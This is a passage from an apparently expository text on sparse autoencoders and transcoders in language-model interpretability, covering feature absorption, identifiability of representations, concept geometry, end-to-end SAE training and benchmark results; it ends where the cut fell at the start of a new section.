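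In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) formally describe how such dictionaries correspond. They treat a latent as a rule for when it fires, paired with a direction that it adds. In their model of splitting, the narrower latents all keep the original latent's direction, and each fires on a different share of the original's inputs. Their model of absorption has the same form as the merged dictionary.

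Combining the two models shows that merging is splitting followed by fusion. The split divides the parent latent into $p_1$, which fires on animals other than dogs, and $p_2$, which fires on dogs. Both add the direction $p$. Since $p_2$ and $c$ fire on the same inputs, one latent with direction $p + c$ can then replace them.

| Dictionary | Active on a cat | Active on a dog | Average active latents | Average L1 penalty | Contributions to the reader on a dog |
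|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $p$ | $p$ and $c$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 and 3 |
| Split | $p_1$ | $p_2$ and $c$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 and 3 |
| Merged | $p$ | $m$ | 0.25 | 0.27 | 5 |

Splitting leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged, and the saving comes from merging. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate this saving for a parent whose strength is always $r$ times the child's. With directions of length one, it is proportional to $(1 + r) - \sqrt{1 + r^2}$. This is positive for every $r$ above zero, so the merged dictionary has the lower L1 penalty.

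They match the latents of two dictionaries by giving each latent a mass equal to its average squared activation. They then find the optimal transport plan for moving one dictionary's mass onto the other, which favors moves between similar latents. In the example, $p$ and $c$ have masses of 0.25 and 0.05, and the merged dictionary's remaining parent latent and $m$ have masses of 0.20 and 0.10. If similarity means firing on the same inputs, the optimal plan sends 80% of the parent's mass to the remaining parent latent, and the other 20% to $m$ along with all of the child's mass. The 20% is the share of the parent's activity that the merged latent has absorbed.

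However, the answer depends on the measure of similarity. The child latent and the merged latent fire on exactly the same inputs, so their similarity by activation is 1. Their similarity by direction is only 0.71, because the child adds $c$ and the merged latent adds $m = p + c$. A third measure compares how a reader's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. For the reader above, removing $c$ lowers the output on a dog by 3 and removing $m$ lowers it by 5, so the effects have the same sign and the similarity is again 1. If $w \cdot c$ were $-1$ instead, removing $c$ would raise the output by 1, removing $m$ would lower it by 1, and the similarity would drop to $-1$. The optimal plan would then send all of the child's mass to the remaining parent latent, which never fires on dogs.

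Suvorikova and colleagues give a similar example of this reversal. Later layers can therefore affect which latents we regard as counterparts, even though they can't determine which dictionary is correct. The neat percentages also hold only if the parent's and child's strengths are proportional and no other latents compete for the mass. The researchers caution that, in a full dictionary, the fractions do not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

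### Networks with identical predictions

The same freedom exists between whole networks. A language model's last layer produces a vector $h(x)$ for the text $x$, and each possible next token $y$ has its own output vector $u(y)$, known as its unembedding. The model's prediction is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x) \cdot u(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(h(x) \cdot u(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form always make the same predictions, then their last-layer vectors are related by $h'(x) = A\,h(x)$ for a single invertible matrix $A$. The proof starts from the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$. Its logarithm is $h(x) \cdot (u(a) - u(b))$, and this must be equal in both models. If the vectors have $d$ entries, $d$ suitable pairs of tokens give $d$ linear equations. Writing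 the differences between token vectors as the columns of $U$ and $U'$, we get

$$U'^{\top}h'(x) = U^{\top}h(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h'(x) = (U'^{\top})^{-1}U^{\top}h(x).$$

This requires $U$ and $U'$ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting the condition takes at least $d + 1$ tokens, and language models easily exceed that. The theorem also assumes that the two models have vectors of the same size and make identical predictions, and it covers only the last layer.

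Real models meet these assumptions only approximately. Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last-layer vectors were much closer to linearly related than the vectors from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't cover models of different sizes that make different predictions.

The theorem rules out arbitrary nonlinear differences between the two models, but allows angles and lengths to differ. For example, $A$ could keep $p$ where it is and move $c$ to $p + c$, so that the parent direction and the child's addition are 45 degrees apart instead of perpendicular. If $w$ also changed from $2p + 3c$ to $2p + c$, the reader's dot products with the two directions would still be 2 and 3. No test of the two models' predictions could show which angle is "right". But an SAE's loss depends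 on lengths, so SAEs trained on the two models could learn different dictionaries even though the models behave identically.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the theorem to next-token predictors that have different vector sizes or don't meet the diversity condition. The linear relation then holds only after projecting the vectors onto the subspaces that affect predictions. Any part of $h(x)$ that doesn't affect the probabilities can differ arbitrarily between the models. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Perpendicularity can hold in one model and not in another, because an invertible matrix can change the angle between vectors.

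### Taking angles from the output layer

Whether a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to what a child concept adds to it therefore depends on how one measures angles. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, base this choice on the output layer. They look for a transformation that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as the language of the output and the sex of the person it describes can. In practice, they subtract the average token vector and rescale the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction, a procedure called whitening. A compensating change to $h(x)$ keeps the predictions the same.

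They then define what it means for a vector to represent "animal". Adding it to $h(x)$ must make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different animals, such as mammals and birds. If such a vector exists, every animal word has the same dot product with it, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of lengths, it follows that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{dog}} - \ell_{\text{animal}},$$

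where $\ell$ denotes a concept's vector. Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For 593 noun concepts, they estimated a vector from some of the words and checked it on others. The held-out words mostly had projections near the predicted value and random words had projections near zero. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

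In the notation of the example, $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is $p$, $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ is $m$ and their difference is $c$. The theorem supports the assumption that $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, but it involves all three vectors and is compatible with both $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$. It doesn't determine whether a latent for "dog" should point along $m$ or $c$, or whether the parent latent should fire on dogs. The method also requires a list of concepts in advance and covers only the last layer. The predictions are the same under any invertible transformation, so the choice of this transformation depends on the researchers' requirement about independent concepts.

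*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that, without whitening, an SAE trained on token vectors learned completely different features, which seemed to have no coherent meaning. This is a reason to prefer whitening for interpretable latents, but it is not evidence that later computation requires it.

### Is the perpendicularity informative?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening would produce this result for almost any set of concepts. Suppose that six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length one. Call the first three "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". With Park and colleagues' choice of lengths, the blegg vector is the average of the vectors for a, b and c. Its dot product with the lant vector is 1/3, which is also its own squared length, so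 the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to it. The invented hierarchy passes the test. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this relation as written, but the argument works with the average.)

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space that large. Golechha and colleagues found similar patterns for categories of random words and for an untrained matrix of token vectors. "Joy" and "sadness" were also roughly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

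Replying to an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park's team agreed that their first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. When they paired each child category with a random parent, the vectors were no longer perpendicular, so high dimension alone can't explain the result. When they shuffled the token vectors but kept the categories nested, the vectors stayed perpendicular, because a child category's words also belong to its parent and this overlap was enough to produce the effect. When they then estimated parent and child vectors from separate words, perpendicularity disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This control is the most convincing evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

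Even when a parent concept's vector $p$ is nearly perpendicular to the difference $c$ between a child's vector and its parent's, this may not reflect how the network computes. Words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, fitted a simple curve to this relationship and constructed word vectors from the curve alone, without any later layers. In these vectors, too, $c$ was nearly perpendicular to $p$, while random parents gave clearly different results. The two can therefore be nearly perpendicular even if no later layer uses them separately. The theory applies directly to simple word vectors, and Nava and Wyart have not extended it to the training of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

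### Where the argument stops applying

The dictionaries $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$ are equivalent on inputs where both give the same reconstruction, when the loss depends only on that reconstruction.

The two autoencoders can give different outputs on inputs outside the data. Given the vector $c$ alone, the parent-plus-child autoencoder returns $c$. The merged one activates its latent for $m$ and returns $p + c$, so the reader outputs 5 instead of 3. A researcher could create such a vector by intervening on the network, but it would represent "dog" without "animal", and the network's response to it may not reveal anything about its normal operation.

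Derivatives can also distinguish the two autoencoders. If the animal component of a dog falls from 1 to 0.9, the parent-plus-child autoencoder reproduces the change, and the reader's output falls from 5 to 4.8. The merged autoencoder still returns $p + c$ because its parent latent is already inactive, so the output stays at 5. A loss that compares rates of change, as in Jacobian matching, can therefore detect a difference that a loss on outputs does not.

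Penalties on individual connections also depend on the dictionary. The reader's weights on the latents are 2 and 3 with one dictionary and 2 and 5 with the other, although the total contribution on each input is the same. A penalty on the number or size of these weights could be lower for either dictionary, depending on what the reader computes.

The most important exception in practice is imperfect reconstruction, since real SAEs always leave some error. Suppose that only one latent may fire on each input. The parent-plus-child dictionary must then drop either $p$ or $c$ on a dog, and the squared error in $x$ is 1 in both cases. But the reader's output is 2 if $p$ remains and 3 if $c$ remains, while the correct value is 5. The merged dictionary makes no error, so a loss on the reader's output favours merging here. If the reader did not depend on $c$, however, keeping $p$ would give the correct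 output on dogs, and merging would bring no benefit. Later layers can therefore affect what a dictionary keeps when it can't keep everything. Their influence shrinks as reconstruction improves, because for a smooth $f$ the difference between two outputs is at most the distance between the reconstructions times the fastest rate at which $f$ changes.

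## Training dictionaries on the model's output

Real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, and some errors affect a model's predictions much more than others. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed training SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation vector. They argue that a standard SAE may waste many latents on patterns that reduce squared error but have little effect on the model's predictions.

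They call this end-to-end training. For each text in the training data, it has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its next-token probabilities $y$.
2. Run it again, but replace the activation vector $x$ at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The remaining layers compute new probabilities $\hat{y}$ from $\hat{x}$.
3. Measure how far $\hat{y}$ is from $y$, add a sparsity penalty, and adjust the SAE to reduce the total. The gradient passes back through the later layers, but the model's own weights stay frozen.

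The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) = \sum_t y_t \log \frac{y_t}{\hat{y}_t},$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. If two tokens each had a probability of 0.5 and the reconstruction changes this to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51.

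Braun and colleagues compared three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \phi \sum_i |z_i|,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i |z_i|,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i |z_i| + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert^2.$$

The local loss is the standard one, with $\phi$ as the weight of the sparsity penalty. The pure end-to-end loss replaces the squared error with the KL divergence. The last loss ("ds" stands for "downstream") also has a term, with weight $\beta$, that penalizes differences between the normal and modified runs at later layers. The SAE sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $x^{(k)}$ and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ are the activation vectors at a later layer $k$ in the normal and modified runs.

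The extra term addresses the risk that an SAE produces the right output in an unusual way, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may also encourage the SAE to learn features that are less important. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives, so later vectors can still contain information that no layer uses, and the term penalizes the SAE for losing it.

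### Which errors count

If the reconstruction error is small, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\hat{x} - x)^{\top} G(x)\,(\hat{x} - x),$$

where the matrix $G(x)$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each direction. The local loss instead gives an error the same weight in every direction. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that two activation vectors can be close in ordinary distance but far apart in their effect on predictions, and vice versa.

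This difference is enough to solve the example of the ten neurons that compute a square, where the next layer uses only the component of the activation vector along $w$. Suppose we train an SAE on that layer's output, and one of its latents has a unit-length direction $d$. To produce the right output by itself, the latent must fire at strength $(w \cdot x)/(w \cdot d)$. The L1 penalty is smallest when $d$ points along $w$, so output training should find the direction that PCA and ordinary SAEs would probably miss. But a TopK SAE has no penalty on strength, so any direction that isn't perpendicular to $w$ would work equally well.

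For the parent direction $p$ and the child's addition $c$, the result depends on what later layers use and on the dictionary's capacity.

Suppose the later layers ignore one direction, so that they respond to animals but never distinguish dogs from other animals. A single latent along $p$ that fires on every animal then gives the right output with an average L1 penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.27 for the merged dictionary $\{p, m\}$. Training on the output therefore selects $p$ alone. The parent latent has no gap, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for dogs. If the later layers use only $c$, a single latent along $c$ is enough, with a penalty of 0.05.

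**The dictionary is too small.** With room for only one latent, the local loss leads to hedging, and the best direction is $p + 0.24c$. For output training, we again ignore the penalty and the bias terms. If an error along $c$ changes the output a tenth as much as an equal error along $p$, the best direction becomes $p + 0.20c$. If it changes the output ten times as much, the best direction becomes $p + 0.96c$, and the latent hardly fires on animals other than dogs. Output training can therefore change which feature a small dictionary mainly represents, but the latent still mixes the two directions.

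When later layers use both directions and the dictionary has room for both, the parent-plus-child and merged dictionaries give the same output. The sparsity penalty then determines which one training favours, and as in local training, that is the merged dictionary.

A real SAE must represent thousands of features with a limited number of active latents, and all of these situations probably occur together. We should expect output training to remove latents for distinctions the model doesn't use, but we have much less reason to expect it to undo absorption when the model uses both the parent and child features.

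### Results on GPT-2 Small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, each starting with 46,080 latents, on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. To compare dictionaries of similar quality, they chose three SAEs at layer 6 that increased the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and is 3.139 without an SAE. The table counts a latent as live if it fires at least once in 500,000 tokens.

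| Training | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Pure end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With equal numbers of active latents, both output-trained kinds raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. Giving the local SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data made no noticeable difference. Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The figures for live latents are less informative, because a higher learning rate reduced them for all three kinds.

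The output-trained SAEs have fewer active latents, perhaps because they dropped information that the model doesn't use, or perhaps because they merged more features. Since merging also lowers the average number of active latents, we can't tell from a lower count which dictionary an SAE has learned.

The clearest evidence of dropped information comes from layer 10. In a two-dimensional map of the latents' directions, Braun and colleagues found a region with 593 latents from the local SAE but only 2 from the one with later-layer matching. These latents had no obvious common meaning, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. The component along this direction is extremely large at the first token of a text, where the output-trained SAE reproduced it almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996), but the SAE reproduced it poorly at other tokens (0.262). When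 the researchers replaced the component at those other tokens with values from different texts, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 leading PCA directions. The local SAE had used hundreds of latents to represent a quantity that barely affects the predictions, as critics of activation-based methods would expect.

The output-trained dictionaries were also less clustered. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the most similar direction in the same dictionary. Compared with the local SAE, the average was 0.166 lower for the pure end-to-end SAE and 0.04 lower for the SAE with later-layer matching. They interpret this as less feature splitting, since split latents tend to point in similar directions. In one region of the layer 6 map, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as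 "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the latents of the SAE with later-layer matching responded to "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. The pattern did not hold in a region that mostly contained latents for the marker between documents, where the SAE with later-layer matching had 48 latents and the local one had 2.

Absorption can also produce clusters. The directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, but $p$ and $m$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and two merged latents for different animals would have a similarity of 0.5. Less clustering could therefore mean either less absorption or fewer latents for specific children in the dictionary. The "by" example fits the second explanation better, because the narrow contexts no longer seem to have their own latents.

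The efficiency gains did not make the latents harder to interpret. In automated tests on about 200 latents per dictionary, the local SAEs and those with later-layer matching scored about the same when they had similar numbers of active latents.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Braun and colleagues also trained each kind of SAE twice, with different random seeds, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. The two local SAEs learned similar directions, as did the two with later-layer matching, but the two pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones.

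SAEs with different directions achieved similar sparsity and similar loss. This is strong evidence against using the output alone to define a canonical set of features, because if the criterion had one solution, apart from order and scale, successful training runs should converge on it. A unique best dictionary may still exist that neither run found. Even then, a researcher with two dictionaries that preserve the output about equally well couldn't tell from the output which one was right.

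Pure end-to-end training leaves more freedom than the choice between $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$, because $\hat{x}$ doesn't have to resemble $x$. At layer 6, ignoring the first token of each text, the pure end-to-end SAE's reconstructions averaged 31% of the original vector's length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales each vector before a layer uses it, so a much shorter vector can still have a similar effect, and the L1 penalty favors shorter vectors. Braun and colleagues found that the activations at later layers also remained much further from their normal values than with the other two SAEs, even after correcting for length. They conclude that many sets of features may produce the same output by different routes through the network.

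Matching later layers greatly reduces this freedom. The later vectors still contain the vector from the SAE's own layer, so matching them partly means matching the original activations. The agreement between seeds is therefore probably due more to this constraint than to the output.

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a dictionary is right, either. In the parent-and-child example, the merged dictionary has the lowest loss, so every successful run would learn it, with the same gap in the parent latent. Seed stability is necessary for a dictionary to be canonical, but a dictionary with absorption can have it too.

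Local SAEs don't always learn the same features from different seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compared 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2, stable features became more common in later layers. The agreement that Braun and colleagues found between local SAEs may therefore depend on the SAEs' settings, but this does not make the pure end-to-end result any better as evidence for one correct set of features.

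### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training is expensive because every step requires running the language model with and without the SAE and then passing gradients back through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this work is unnecessary. An SAE can train on the ordinary squared error until the last 25 million tokens and then switch to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

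where $\alpha$ changes with each batch to give the two terms equal size. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's normal loss and its loss with the SAE inserted.

Karvonen compared this method with full end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. The short fine-tune took about half as long and did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, but worse with 20. The end-to-end SAEs in this comparison were trained throughout on both the KL divergence and the squared error at their own layer, unlike either kind of output-trained SAE in the GPT-2 experiments.

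Karvonen also tested a much more limited adjustment, restricting the changes to the SAE's weight matrices to rank 2, so all the decoder directions could move only within one shared plane. This still gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. Adding a small correction after the SAE gave roughly 60% of the benefit, and combining that correction with the full fine-tune helped little more than the fine-tune alone. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs have a common source of error that is easy to correct.

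Most of the improvement is therefore unlikely to come from finding better features. To undo absorption, training would have to remove the "animal" direction from the latent for dogs, the "starts with S" direction from the latent for "short", and the directions of many other unrelated parent features from the latents that absorbed them. Moving every latent within the same plane can't do this.

An experiment by Zeng, Fu and colleagues in *ScopeSAE* (2026) separates the two effects more directly. Their SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct takes each token's activation vector from the layer that most influences the prediction, according to a gradient-based estimate. They froze the encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder, with an added KL term. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 on their scale, although the rule for when each latent fires had not changed. A parent latent that did not fire on dogs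 before such a fine-tune would still not fire on them afterwards, so the output can improve greatly without any reduction in absorption.

### Does output training reduce absorption?

The available scores give no sign that it does. Karvonen evaluated the Gemma-2-2B SAEs with SAEBench, a set of tests that includes a version of the absorption measure. The fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on absorption than the locally trained ones, even though they preserved the model's predictions about as well as the fine-tuned SAEs. They also did worse on three other tests:

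- RAVEL, a causal editing test of the kind described earlier for Paris and Tokyo
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which checks whether removing the latents for one concept disrupts a classifier for that concept and leaves others intact
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which checks whether removing latents can correct a classifier that relies on a misleading cue.

The TPP and SCR results deserve little weight. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores can fall as an SAE trains, and recommends against using either. RAVEL's measure of how well an SAE separates facts was much more consistent when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality.

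Karvonen suggests that end-to-end SAEs may learn features that are more faithful to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests. Absorption scores alone can't rule this out, because they are based on the assumption that a feature such as "starts with S" should have its own latent, and a network might instead use "short" as a single unit. But the end-to-end SAEs didn't preserve the model's output better than the fine-tuned ones, and better preservation would have been the most direct evidence of greater faithfulness. Their lower RAVEL scores also count against the suggestion, because RAVEL tests how latents affect the model's answers, not just whether people can interpret them.

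The order of the training data might also explain the lower scores. Local training can shuffle stored activation vectors, so each batch contains tokens from many texts. Computing the KL divergence requires intact passages, and neighbouring tokens in a passage resemble each other. Karvonen proposes that this similarity harms end-to-end training and that much larger batches could help. However, the locally trained SAEs in this comparison received the same data in the same unshuffled order, so the lack of shuffling can explain the difference only if it does more harm when the loss includes KL. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference to the SAEBench scores, though the effect might differ over a full end-to-end run.

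Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and instead made small changes to the language model so that its predictions with the SAE inserted were closer to the original ones. This closed 30–55% of the loss gap for SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. For an SAE they had trained themselves on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption score barely changed, going from 0.205 to 0.210 (lower is better). But because the SAE was fixed, the experiment can't show which latents it would have learned under an output-based loss.

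Google DeepMind's newer SAEs for its Gemma 3 models use separate methods for the two problems. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a few of the SAEs end-to-end, using a version of Karvonen's loss with an adjustable weight on the KL term. To reduce absorption, the team used a version of the Matryoshka loss, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. That loss gives general features such as "animal" an advantage that matching the output does not give them.

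## Transcoders: imitating a layer's computation

The dictionaries discussed so far rebuild an activation vector, even when the loss depends on the model's output. A transcoder instead imitates a computation. It is a sparse network that receives the same input as one component of the model and is trained to produce the same output.

The component a transcoder imitates is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the values of its neurons, and multiplies those values by a second matrix. The model then adds the result to the activation vector.

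Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the method its first thorough test. Their transcoders have the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but a different target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. The transcoder is trained to approximate the MLP's output on $x$, whereas an SAE would be trained to reconstruct $x$ itself.

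In an SAE, a latent's encoder direction detects a feature in a vector, and its decoder direction puts the same feature back. In a transcoder, the encoder direction determines which inputs make the latent fire, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the layer's output. The two directions don't have to be similar. For example, a latent could respond to "Eiffel" and add a direction for "Paris". A transcoder is in effect a wider version of the MLP it imitates, in which each neuron fires on few inputs.

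The loss depends on the function the MLP computes and the inputs it gets from earlier layers, but not on later layers. If the MLP writes to a direction that no later component reads, the transcoder still has to reproduce it. But the transcoder doesn't have to reproduce information that never reaches the MLP's output. In the earlier example of ten neurons that compute a square, the nine unused directions don't affect the loss of a transcoder trained on the final sum. The transcoder could still approximate the square with different neurons from the original ten.

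Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for tracing how features affect one another. The effect of one SAE latent on another across an MLP passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a measurement on one input may not hold for the next. Between two transcoder latents at the same position, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

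where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the first and $e_j$ the encoder direction of the second. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product involves a later reader, but researchers calculate it after training, so it has no influence on which latents the transcoder learns.

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, transcoder latents were at least as interpretable as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

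### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In this skip transcoder, the latents only need to account for what a linear map can't. The parent-and-child example has three inputs ($0$, $p$ and $p + c$), and a linear map with a constant term can fit any outputs for them. A skip transcoder could therefore imitate any layer on these data without using any latents. Real data are far more varied, but a feature that a layer transforms almost linearly might still have no latent of its own.

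A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs of a model at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it because consecutive layers often seem to strengthen the same feature, and separate transcoders would need a latent for it in each layer. A cross-layer latent reads the activation vector at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. The predicted output at layer $l$ is

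$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)}\, z^{(k)},$$

where $z^{(k)}$ lists the latents that read from layer $k$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{k,i} \tanh\!\big(\kappa\, \lVert w_i^{(k)} \rVert\, z_i^{(k)}\big),$$

where $w_i^{(k)}$ joins all of a latent's decoder directions into one long vector and $\kappa$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off, this comes closer than L1 to counting the active latents.

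Later layers help determine these latents, since the outputs of later MLPs are among the targets. But the loss depends on what those MLPs output, not on which parts of their input they use.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that replacing all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders preserved the overall composition of pictures but changed textures and small objects.

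For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can make the replacement's outputs match the model's exactly by adding the transcoder's errors back in as constants and fixing the attention patterns. Even so, they note that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the model. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond to perturbations.

### Recovering known neurons

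The most favourable evidence for transcoders comes from a model whose units are known. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained small language models on simple children's stories. The main model has five layers and activation vectors with 256 entries. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at each position, which makes the neurons specialise. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text about equally well.

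They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer's MLP, both with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The SAE learned to reconstruct the MLP's output, while the transcoder learned to predict that output from the MLP's input. For each real neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the neuron's output direction.

| Measure | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
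| Average cosine similarity to the neurons' output directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24 on the first measure, so the SAE did better than chance, but the transcoder did much better still. The transcoder's encoder directions matched the neurons' input directions less well, at 0.564. The transcoder's advantage over the SAE persisted with 4 or 16 active latents, with BatchTopK, with a Matryoshka loss, and across three random seeds.

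The SAE fails even though the data fit its assumptions perfectly. Every output is a sum of eight directions from a fixed set of 8,192, with non-negative weights. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that imitating a function constrains the latents more than reconstructing a vector does.

The gap may have a simpler explanation. An SAE has to identify which neurons produced a sum of eight directions, and one matrix multiplication may be too crude for that. A transcoder receives the MLP's input, and the model itself selects the neurons by applying one matrix multiplication to that input. The transcoder is therefore the right kind of network for this layer, even in the variants with a different number of active latents. Ordinary MLPs are not sparse in this way, so the gap could be smaller there.

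The test measures how well a method recovers the layer's own units, not whether it finds a latent for every animal. Allowing only eight active neurons makes the model itself more likely to merge features. If the model has a neuron that responds to dogs and writes $p + c$, then the merged latent is correct for this layer.

### Absorption scores

The evidence on absorption in ordinary models is mixed. Paulo and colleagues compared absorption scores for SAEs and skip transcoders at three layers of Gemma-2-2B, with lower scores meaning less absorption.

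| Layer | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3 | 28.6 |
| 14 | 33.1 | 25.0 |
| 18 | 26.3 | 53.3 |

The transcoder did better at two layers but much worse at layer 18, so its average is slightly worse (35.6 compared with 31.9). The layer 18 result is harder to interpret because Chanin and colleagues' original measure stops working after layer 17. But the improvement at the other two layers is modest, and Paulo and colleagues had not expected transcoders to do better on this test.

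Other researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues write in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders can introduce both splitting and absorption. They found that transcoders represent addition with latents for individual sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, although other work suggests that models handle numbers through a more general geometric structure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) remark in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default. The absorption rates they report don't settle the disagreement, because those rates measure how often a latent fires only when its closest neuron does, which is a different sense of "absorption".

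### Same outputs, different computation

We can apply the parent-and-child example to a layer by giving it one neuron for each feature:

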